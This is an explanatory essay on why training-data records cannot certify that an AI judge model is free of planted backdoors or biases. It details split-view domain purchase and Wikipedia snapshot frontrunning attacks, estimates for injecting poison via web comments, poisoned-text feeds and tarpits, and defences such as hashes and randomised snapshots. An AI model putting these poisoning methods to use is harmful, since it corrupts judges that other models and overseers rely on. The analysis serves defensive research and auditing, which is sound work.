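# Why training records cannot rule out poisoned data in an AI judge

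## AI judges, training records and planted behaviour

An AI judge is a language model that assesses what other models produce. It may mark a single answer, pick the better of two, rank a longer list, or watch another model at work and flag behaviour that looks wrong. Developers use these verdicts to train new models, choose between finished ones and oversee those in use, so a fault in one judge can spread to every model it grades. One reason people give for trusting a judge is that its developer can show what text it was trained on and where that text came from. Data poisoning, which means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves, casts doubt on that reason.

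In the simplest case, the model in training answers the same question twice, and the judge reads the question and both answers and outputs a verdict, A or B. If the verdict is A, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like A more likely and answers like B less likely. This repeats over thousands of questions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes training runs with this kind of judge, called a pairwise judge.

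*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a working example in unusual detail. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. For part of one version's training data, the team had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judge sets of answers to the same prompt. They paired the worst answer in each set with another answer, which Olmo learned to favour. In a later stage, a second judge, Qwen3 32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored Olmo's replies to open-ended chat prompts between 0 and 1, and the score served as the training reward.

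### How a judge comes by its behaviour

An AI judge is itself a trained model, and most of its abilities come from the same process used to train any other language model. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and web pages made up 76.1% of the mix. Post-training then uses far less data to turn the model into an assistant, an agent or a judge. Olmo 3's post-training had three parts: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference training, on pairs like those above; and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a reward strengthens the ones that score well.

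Those web pages came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large sample of the web about once a month and gives the copies away. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models that came out from 2019 to 2023. According to the study, developers had used filtered Common Crawl data to train at least 64% of them. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the month's crawl contained 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Anyone who can put up a website can write pages that Common Crawl might copy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that a stranger's blog post might therefore end up in a model's training data.

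Turning a pretrained model into a judge can take very little extra work. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of judge. A prompted judge is a general model that gets its grading instructions when it is used, so its owner can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. A reward model learns its criteria from examples of preferred and rejected answers, and it gives each answer a numerical score, usually without an explanation. A prompted judge's criteria also depend partly on its training data, because the prompt may ask for the "clearer" answer, and what the model treats as clear depends on its training.

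Developers also train prompted judges further. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual method. Each training example consists of a prompt x, two answers y_A and y_B, and a correct verdict c\*. The judge writes its reasoning and then a verdict c, and receives a reward of 1 if c = c\* and 0 otherwise. The reward does not assess how the judge chose and weighed its criteria. It also applies only to the labelled examples, so this stage does not directly reward or penalise what the judge would do on very different inputs.

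### Planted behaviour, with and without a trigger

Suppose a developer is building a judge for recipes, and a spice merchant wants cinnamon to win. The merchant could try *data poisoning* by publishing several hundred invented reports of baking contests in which the cinnamon cake always takes first prize, hoping that a crawler will collect them and a judge will learn from them. A *trigger* is a word, string or circumstance in the input that activates a behaviour. The merchant might choose the phrase "blue teapot method", which ordinary recipes do not contain. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Here, the judge ranks recipes sensibly, except that it puts any recipe containing the phrase first, however bad the recipe is. With an *untriggered planted bias*, the judge gives cinnamon recipes a little extra credit in every comparison. *Planted behaviour*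 means any behaviour that someone deliberately caused through training data, with or without a trigger.

There is no sharp line between a backdoor and an untriggered bias, because every preference depends on something in the input, whether that is the cinnamon or the teapot. In practice, they differ in how often ordinary inputs set off the behaviour. A tester who runs a few thousand normal recipes through the judge has a fair chance of noticing the effect of the cinnamon, but almost no chance of coming across the teapot.

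*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), also includes the attacker's intent in its definition of poisoning. It separates untargeted attacks, which make a model worse across the board, from targeted attacks and backdoors. Untargeted attacks are less worrying in a judge because the damaged judge will do badly on ordinary accuracy tests. Targeted attacks and backdoors are harder to detect because, as the survey explains, large neural networks can memorise a few odd samples and still perform well on normal ones. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor.

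Two related attacks fall outside the definition. Someone with access to the finished model could alter its parameters directly, which Zhao and colleagues class as a model attack. Someone with no access could write an answer that fools a judge that has not been tampered with, which they class as an evasion attack. Neither requires changing the training data, so even perfect training records would not rule them out.

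Training also gives judges biases that nobody intended. Ettinger and colleagues report that model judges, including their own GPT judge, tend to prefer longer answers. They trace the resulting bias in preference data to a history of treating more information as more helpful. For the chat portion of that data, they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) investigates another bias, connected with the language of the answers. Unintended biases may do more total damage than poisoning and need separate work, but only planted behaviour is at issue here.

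An accidental bias and a planted one can look identical from outside. A judge that overrates long answers behaves the same way whether it developed this bias by accident or a vendor of wordy models planted it. But an accidental bias does not change when someone builds a test for it, while a person who plants a behaviour can choose one that the known tests miss.

### The inference from records to trust

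The case for trusting a judge on the strength of its training records runs as follows.

1. The people who rely on the judge know the sources of its training data.
2. Those sources are benign.
3. Training on benign sources produces no planted behaviour.
4. So the judge has no planted behaviour.

The conclusion follows from the three premises if "benign" means the same thing throughout, but the word can mean two things. It can mean that nobody placed text in the sources in order to change the model. Premise 3 is then true almost by definition, but premise 2 is very hard to establish, because a record describes the text that went into a model and usually contains nothing about why the author wrote it. "Benign" can also mean that the text looks harmless to a competent reader. An auditor can at least check premise 2 in that sense by sampling the data, but premise 3 becomes an open empirical claim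 about what harmless-looking text does to a model. The argument is most persuasive when the reader takes the second meaning in premise 2 and the first in premise 3, but it is then invalid.

Premise 1 fails more often than one might expect. Developers often conceal their training data, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance (where a piece of data came from and who could have changed it on the way), attributes this partly to business goals and fear of losing know-how to competitors. The makers of Olmo 3 released every stage, checkpoint and data point, but a Qwen 3 model supplied some of Olmo 3's rewards, and Qwen 3 also wrote some of its training text, including 5.6 billion tokens of rewritten mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues count the Qwen 3 models among those that do not reveal their pretraining data. Even a complete record of Olmo 3's training therefore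 includes output from a model whose own sources are unknown. Any judge trained on machine-written text has the same gap, unless the records of the model that wrote the text are also open.

A record can also be wrong. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026), which proposes documentation standards for clinical language models, warns of "transparency theater", meaning detailed documentation that nobody has verified or that is not tied to the actual training run. Cryptographic proofs can tie a record more closely to a run. But *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which develops such proofs, calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims" about the data. How much a record can establish also depends on how complete it is, which can range from a list of sources to a full copy of the data with a training log.

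Premise 2 depends on who can write to a source, and when. For web data, outsiders have two main routes. They may change the text at a listed address without changing the name in the record, or they may post new text and hope that it gets through the automatic filters between the crawl and the training set. Zhao and colleagues call a thorough check of every sample impractical at this volume. A mostly benign source may still be unsafe, because an attacker does not necessarily need to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus. Anthropic and its partners planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents in every size of model they tried.

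Research on poisoned data that a careful reader would approve addresses premise 3, if "benign" means harmless-looking. *Winter Soldier* (2025) goes furthest, with a method for making a model learn a secret sequence that appears nowhere in its training corpus, so even a search of the complete corpus would not find it.

Rejecting a premise removes support for the conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. A judge whose training sources are unknown may still be free of poisoned data. Poisoned data may also have no effect, because later training removes the planted behaviour or because behaviour planted in a text predictor never shows up in its verdicts as a judge. How often this happens is an empirical question that bears directly on step 4. A judge can carry a backdoor, however, since *BadJudge* (2025) describes judges with backdoors that inflate an attacker's scores.

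### Certifying a judge and raising confidence in it

*Certifying* a judge here means establishing that it has no planted behaviour. People who cite training records sometimes claim to have certified a judge when their evidence only raises confidence in it, by showing that planted behaviour is less likely.

Probability theory makes the difference exact. Let h be the probability that the judge has a planted behaviour before anyone looks at the records. Let a be the chance that a judge with a planted behaviour comes with records that pass inspection, and b the same chance for a clean judge. Once the records have passed, the probability of a planted behaviour is

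h·a / (h·a + (1 − h)·b).

If, for illustration, h is 2%, b is 95% and a is 50%, a pass lowers the probability that the judge is poisoned to about 1.1%. If a is also 95%, the probability stays at 2%, however extensive the records are. As long as h is above zero, the probability reaches zero only when a is zero, meaning that no poisoned judge could have produced such records. Certifying a judge from its records requires a to be zero, but raising confidence in it requires only that a be smaller than b.

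The value of a also depends on the attacker. An attacker who knows what auditors look for will choose text that passes, which pushes a up towards b. But Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender decides how to inspect the data and the trained model. A good archive lets the defender do this even months later, with methods that did not exist when the attacker wrote the text. Even then, passing the inspection proves that a judge is not poisoned only if the new method would have caught every poisoned judge.

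How much confidence is enough depends on how the verdicts are used. For the recipe judge, halving a small risk is enough to justify some paperwork. A judge that supplies the reward for training other models calls for more confidence, because a model in training, or the people who write its training prompts, can influence which inputs the judge sees. Even if a backdoor's trigger would appear only once in a million random comparisons, someone who knows the trigger can make it appear as often as they like.

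## Changing what a recorded source contains

A list of training sources usually identifies each source by name or web address. The content at an address can change while the address stays the same, so a source that was benign when somebody chose it may no longer be benign when a developer copies it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how far someone with little money and no inside help could exploit this to get altered data into well-known datasets. Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data and studied what harm would follow. The version published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024 has updated figures.

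An attacker's method depends on how the dataset's makers publish it. Some publish only an index, which is a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, because copies of the content would cost too much to store or would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants the dataset has to fetch the content from those addresses. Other datasets are snapshots, for which a curator copies the content at a particular time and gives everyone the same copy. Attackers can use *split-view poisoning* against an index and *frontrunning* against a snapshot.

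### Split-view poisoning

The holder of a domain name must keep paying to renew it, and if the payments stop, anyone can register it. An attacker who does so controls every address under that domain and can serve any content from it. If a dataset's index lists some of those addresses, people who download the dataset afterwards can receive something different from what its makers saw, which is why the attack is called "split-view" poisoning. The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset. They cannot change the captions, add addresses to the index or alter copies that people downloaded before the attacker registered the domain.

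Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres failed in both May and August 2022, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They then calculated how much of each dataset someone could control by spending $1,000 on domains, starting with those that hosted the most images per dollar.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
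|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | at least 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | at least 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | at least 33 |
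| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively. Older datasets have more expired domains, but even new ones have some. COYO-700M was released during the researchers' study, and $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it that day, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the addresses.

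Buying an expired domain lets an attacker alter only the copies of a dataset that people download afterward. To find out how often people still download these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each one, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged the requests and answered them with an error, so nobody received altered data. They counted an internet address as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for listed images. By this count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The count probably misses some downloads that were spread across several internet addresses.

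They also tested whether changing so small a share of the data could affect a model. They trained a version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, on LAION-400M after replacing some of its images on their own machines. For each target, they chose one image and a wrong label, such as "apple", and put that image in place of 1,000 images whose captions mentioned the label. All the replaced images came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, yet the model gave the chosen image the wrong label for 60% of the targets. A second test tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag harmless pictures as sexual content, and it succeeded for about 90% of the targets. Each test had only ten targets and both relied on the same training run, so the percentages are rough.

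The safety filter counts as a judge here because it screens another model's output, but it judges pictures, and the datasets in the table consist of captioned pictures. A judge of text learns mostly from corpora such as Common Crawl, which store the text itself, so everyone who downloads a given month's crawl gets the same pages. Split-view poisoning threatens a text judge only where someone in the supply chain fetched pages from a list of addresses. The 1,000-image result is also weak evidence of how many documents it would take to poison a language model, which learns differently.

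### Frontrunning

An attacker can poison training data from Wikipedia even though volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, so developers train on the periodic snapshots it offers instead. A snapshot does not change after publication, so it keeps any malicious edit that was on the page at the moment of copying, even if a moderator removes the edit from the live page ten minutes later. An attacker who can predict that moment can make the edit just before it.

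When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshots, its staff took one of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of every month. Copying took most of a day and went through the articles in a fixed order, at a similar pace each time. The researchers could therefore predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. They made no edits themselves. To estimate how long a malicious edit would last, they used the public edit history from January 2021 to June 2022 to measure how long editors took to revert changes. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

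An edit can fail because it comes too late, after the article has been copied, or too early, so that someone reverts it first. The researchers combined the two risks into an estimate of the share of edits that would succeed:

A = (1/N) · Σ (1 − rᵢ) · eᵢ

Here N is the number of articles, rᵢ is the probability that editors revert the edit to article i before the copy, and eᵢ is 1 if the edit is in time and 0 if it is late. With the best choice of timing, A was 0.065, or 6.5%. This is far below 32% because nobody outside knows exactly when an article is copied. The researchers could only establish an interval for each article, so they conservatively counted an edit as late if it was made after the interval began and required it to survive until the interval ended.

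The 6.5% figure is an average over articles, so it is best read as the chance that one well-timed edit to a random article ends up in the snapshot. An attacker who wanted to corrupt 6.5% of Wikipedia would have to edit all of it in about a day, and Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on editing speed and bans would probably prevent that. They also chose the best timing with hindsight, which raises the estimate, though they think an attacker could come close by studying more past snapshots. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. It assumes one attempt per article, but an attacker could repeat the edit after each reversion. It is also based on how long edits lasted before someone reverted them, and an edit subtle enough to escape notice would last much longer.

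Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier to poison. The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more vulnerable than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Copying a small edition takes less time and proceeds at a steadier pace, so the timing is easier to predict. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

For a judge that works in English, Wikipedia may now be too small a share of the training data for frontrunning to matter much. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. An attacker who poisoned 6.5% of those articles would reach only about 0.004% of the corpus. However,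 the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share. In experiments by Anthropic and its partners, 250 were enough. At a success rate of 6.5%, getting that many poisoned articles into one snapshot would take about 3,800 edits. Those edits would affect only a small fraction of Wikipedia, but editors would probably notice a wave of vandalism that large.

### An accurate list of unseen content

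Suppose the spice merchant from the recipe example buys the lapsed domain of a baking club whose pages are on a judge's list of sources. The merchant replaces the club's recipes with invented contest reports in which cinnamon always wins, and the developer downloads them. A month later the merchant restores the recipes. An auditor who checks the record finds a correct address, visits it and reads harmless recipes. Every entry in the record is true, and nobody at the developer has lied, but the site no longer contains the text that trained the judge.

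At least three dates matter for a recorded source: when someone chose it, when the developer downloaded it, and when the auditor looked at it. A list of addresses alone doesn't show what the source contained on any of those dates. Adding the download date helps only if someone else saved the same content around that time. Even a copy from the same day is weaker evidence than the developer's own copy, because a server can return different pages to different visitors.

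The list looks the same whether or not the merchant bought the domain. So if the inspection covers only the list, then a = b in the earlier formula, and a pass is no evidence that this attack didn't happen.

Frontrunning leaves better evidence. If the record says only "Wikipedia", an auditor will probably read the live article, from which a moderator has long since removed the edit. If it specifies the snapshot, the auditor can open the file the developer used and find the edit, provided they know what to look for. A record that specifies a fixed copy therefore lets an auditor inspect the text the developer used, which a list of names or addresses does not, but that text may still be poisoned.

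### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different images since the dataset's release. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they checked domains that hosted more than ten images and found one match. A speculator had bought that domain and was answering every request with an advertisement.

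The researchers found LAION-400M harder to check because they had no original images, only the numerical summaries that a CLIP model had made of them. By August 2022, 183 million images on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains no longer matched their summaries. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

This is fair evidence that nobody had bought up large parts of these two datasets by mid-2022, but much weaker evidence against a small, careful attack. Altering 1,000 images was enough in the CLIP experiment. If a buyer had altered that many in LAION-400M, they would have been hidden among 183 million ordinary changes. The search also did not cover Wikipedia edits or text crawls.

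People have since begun to publish poisoned text openly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a live feed that generates new poisoned text at every request. The researchers collected 2,000 documents from it and tried to trace its spread by searching the web and code indexes for distinctive strings. This failed because each error they confirmed by hand appeared in only one of the documents, and the strings that recurred were clean material reused from real sources. They relied instead on records of what crawlers had fetched. The feed is an extreme case of the problem with addresses, since two visitors never receive the same text. For the same reason, failing to find known poisoned strings in a corpus is poor evidence that it contains no poisoned text.

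### Hashes and snapshot timing

The standard protection against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. The dataset's makers publish a hash of each image along with its address, and the downloader discards any file whose hash does not match. A new domain owner can then remove an image from the dataset but cannot replace it. A hash does not protect against content that was poisoned before the hash was computed. This may matter for LAION-400M, because its hashes must come from a later download if no original images survive.

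Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but hardly anyone used them. Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. After they warned the maintainers, six more datasets published hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four LAION datasets. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. COYO-700M offers only a perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, and an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4, OBELISC and the RefinedWeb dataset for the Falcon models) came without cryptographic hashes.

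The main reason for this reluctance is that a strict check throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. Most of the other online images had changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing or re-encoding. A developer who requires matching hashes therefore keeps only a third of the original dataset. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to a preference for accurate models over secure ones.

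The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new weakness in them. Carlini and colleagues agreed that the attack depends on missing checks, but replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked them. For anyone who relies on training records, whether a particular judge's developer checked the hashes matters more than whether hashes could have stopped the attack, and a dataset's name does not show whether the developer checked.

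Hashes do not help against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is part of the official snapshot, so the hash matches. The defence is to make the attacker keep the edit in place for longer. One option is to copy the articles in random order. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the copying is spread over 24 hours, an edit made at a random time has only about a 10% chance of being live when its article is copied. The other option is to hold the snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted moderators before release. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both options depend on someone recognising the edit as malicious, which an attacker can make less likely by choosing an obscure article or writing something that looks true to a human reader.

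Both defences also assume that the people who maintain and distribute the dataset are honest. A compromised maintainer could give different users different lists, each with hashes that match its own content. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of every address, caption and hash, so that users could confirm they had all received the same list.

Government agencies have since taken up most of these recommendations. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI data security in May 2025. The NSA lists itself, CISA, the FBI and the Australian Signals Directorate among the agencies behind it. In the text published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the agencies call both attacks "viable threats" and recommend hashes, checks at download, regular re-scraping by curators, and randomised or delayed snapshots. They also write that attackers could poison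 "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia. This wording implies an upper limit, but the figure is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

Wikipedia's snapshots have changed as well. Wikimedia, which runs the site, now provides them monthly and directs users of the old XML files to a new export system. A 2026 post on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker, confirms that the database files no longer follow the schedule of the 1st and 20th. The 6.5% estimate depended on the order and pace of the old process, so it does not automatically apply to the new one. A new schedule alone is not a defence, because the risk still depends on whether outsiders can predict when an article will be copied and whether anyone reviews recent edits before release.

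Neither defence works well for the broad web crawls that supply most of the text in a corpus like Olmo 3's. If a domain has been sold, a crawler that returns to it copies whatever the new owner has put there, and that text becomes an authentic part of the month's crawl. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre text, such data has no original, curated version to hash and no trusted curator to spot malicious changes. The agencies suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many different sites, which raises the attacker's costs but would also discard much of what makes the web useful for training. They advise organisations that cannot check crawled data themselves to avoid it until there is a better basis for trusting it. A developer who starts from somebody else's pretrained model can hardly follow that advice, because the crawled text is already in the model.

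## Posting text that survives crawling and filtering

An attacker can get text into a web crawl without owning a website, because many sites publish what their visitors write. The spice merchant could leave a comment under a recipe on someone else's baking blog, and the next crawler to copy the page would copy the comment too. The comment would reach a judge's training data only if the extraction software, which strips out menus and code, kept it and the page then passed through the curation pipeline, the automatic steps that filter and deduplicate crawled pages before training.

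If the comment gets through, a list of sources will correctly give the blog's domain. But that points to the blogger, who may be entirely trustworthy, instead of the merchant who wrote the sentence.

### The odds for a public comment

Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach a training corpus, using a method they call HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(inclusion) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

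P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can place text on a page drawn at random from a crawl. P(captured) is the chance that the text survives extraction, given that someone placed it. P(not filtered) is the chance that the page passes the filters, given that the text was placed and survived extraction. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent.

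For the first number, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real sites, to avoid harming anyone. Instead they took stored copies of the pages, replaced existing comments with short question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software used for Olmo 3's corpus, Dolma 3. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Dolma 3's filters came last. Rule-based checks on such things as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which makes 5.5% overall. So

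0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

The poison accounts for little of the loss in filtering. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, and they do not consider the difference from the poisoned pages significant. The filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment passes usually depends on the article above it.

At these odds, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would need to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Of those pages, 96.6% have no comment section and can be skipped after a quick check, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)). Graf and colleagues consider this volume well within reach of automated commenting.

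The true odds are probably lower. In a larger count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the inclusion estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Some sites also have bot defences that are not visible in a stored page, and moderators delete spam. The 0.13% estimate also does not account for the chance that a crawler will return while the comment is still up, because the researchers sampled pages that Common Crawl had already visited.

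It is also unclear whether 250 is the right target. That number comes from experiments with a different kind of document, and a few dozen words at the bottom of a long page may teach a model less. Graf and colleagues shifted the preferences of small models with comment-style text, but they set the amount as a share of all training tokens and did not test a fixed count of 250.

They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, to show that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. But 0.13% is an upper limit that no attacker would come near, because it requires a comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section, or about 73 million pages for a crawl the size of August 2026's. The two percentages also have different denominators, since the first is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the filtered corpus.

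How well the estimate applies to a particular judge depends on how its developer collected and filtered the data. The filter results come from one open pipeline, and Common Crawl stands in for the private crawlers of large AI companies, which may visit other pages and filter them differently. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would not be surprising. Comments would still be a possible route, but if the odds of each one surviving were a tenth of the estimate, the attacker would need about 63,000 comments, and someone might notice that many.

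Some developers have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which can remove more poison than the filters do. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and an artificial trigger string in 6.7%, but a plain claim that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. In the merchant's case, rewriting would probably remove a nonsense trigger but would often leave the praise of cinnamon intact.

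### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that buying online advertisements does not get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, at least when an automated exchange places them. Anyone can pay to advertise on other people's pages, and site owners seldom review each advertisement, but Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and does not run the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Of more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

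An attacker does little better when the crawler runs the scripts. The researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, and about three quarters of the ad slots filled with a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but the researchers checked it by hand and found that none came from an advertiser. P(captured) is therefore close to zero, however many advertisements the attacker buys. This result does not extend to sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text.

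### Output from deployed anti-AI tools

HALFLIFE is a simulation, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced bad text that other people had actually put online. Besides the Poison Fountain feed, the study followed the output of crawler tarpits, programs that waste a crawler's time by answering it with an endless maze of machine-made pages. It found eight public addresses that people on Reddit had named as running such tools, and collected every copy of their pages that Common Crawl had stored between January and June 2026.

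Three of the eight addresses had tool output in the archive, 564 distinct documents in total. Of these, 495 came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and 14 from Poison Fountain, the only one of the three built to corrupt training data. The other five addresses had no output in the archive, for ordinary reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another displayed its text only after a script ran, so the archive holds the page without its text.

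The researchers then searched FineWeb, a public training corpus made from filtered Common Crawl pages. Its crawls end in June 2025, so they could look only for Nepenthes pages. They scanned two crawls with more than 443 million documents, in which 36 captured Nepenthes pages could have appeared, and found one. Its timestamp matches the archived copy to the second. When they ran archived Nepenthes pages through a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived, so they would have expected to find about one of the 36. One page is a small sample, but it is a useful check on whether simulated filtering can predict what happens in a real corpus.

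Tarpit text is mostly word salad, so a filter may catch it. Poison Fountain's output is harder to filter because it reads like ordinary code and technical writing. Three annotators checked 322 sampled documents by hand and found at least one defect, such as broken logic or an invented fact, in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source code from GitHub. Of the hand-checked code that passed, 65.2% was defective, so filtering barely changed the proportion.

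The filters were built to test whether a file parses, whether it repeats itself and whether it looks like human writing. None of them tests whether the code works as described or whether a baseball team named in the text exists. The three text pipelines kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose. They removed the rest mainly because it was formatted like technical documentation, and two of them removed nearly all genuine documentation as well. A classifier trained to rate educational value scored the poisoned prose slightly above FineWeb's own text.

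Asking language models to look for the errors did not work well here. Six models received the same instructions as the human annotators. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with one another at 0.92.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* has two gaps that matter for a judge. The code result assumes that someone uploads Poison Fountain's output to public repositories, because StarCoder2 was trained on those and not on web pages. More importantly, the researchers trained no models on what they collected. Fourteen documents with scattered, unrelated errors may have no effect at all, and a backdoor would need many documents that all teach the same behavior. The researchers did run three published attacks with proven effects through the same pipelines, and the poisoned versions survived at rates within 6.4 percentage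 points of the clean originals. The filters therefore also fail to separate working poison from clean data, but nobody has shown that Poison Fountain's output works.

### Attempts to influence models through the web

To establish that someone has poisoned a model through the open web, an investigator would have to show that the author of a text meant it for models, that a crawler stored it, that a model trained on it, and that this training changed the model's answers. The best-known cases each lack at least one of these. Many involve retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web while answering and uses the pages it finds. Planted pages can change such answers within days without training, and blocking the pages undoes the effect.

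The clearest evidence of intent is a contract between the Israeli government and Clock Tower X, the firm of the American political consultant Brad Parscale. According to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), the contract is worth $46.5 million, and Parscale promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Most of the sites get a few hundred visitors a month. Parscale confirmed the aim in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. Neither account shows that a model learned anything from the sites. The contract also pays for monthly search engine optimisation, which suggests that the plan relies at least partly on chatbots retrieving the sites when they answer questions.

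A Chinese television investigation showed someone deliberately changing AI models' answers with fake articles, but again through retrieval. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used software to produce more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that regulators and experts call this practice data poisoning, although the companies involved were trying to steer what an AI system retrieves. Training records would not cover this practice, because the articles can influence answers without entering a training set.

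The most frequently cited case is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages, with over 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming", argues that propagandists can corrupt language models from the inside and offers the network as evidence. No contract has surfaced, so the network's intent is inferred from how it operates, but the inference is reasonable.

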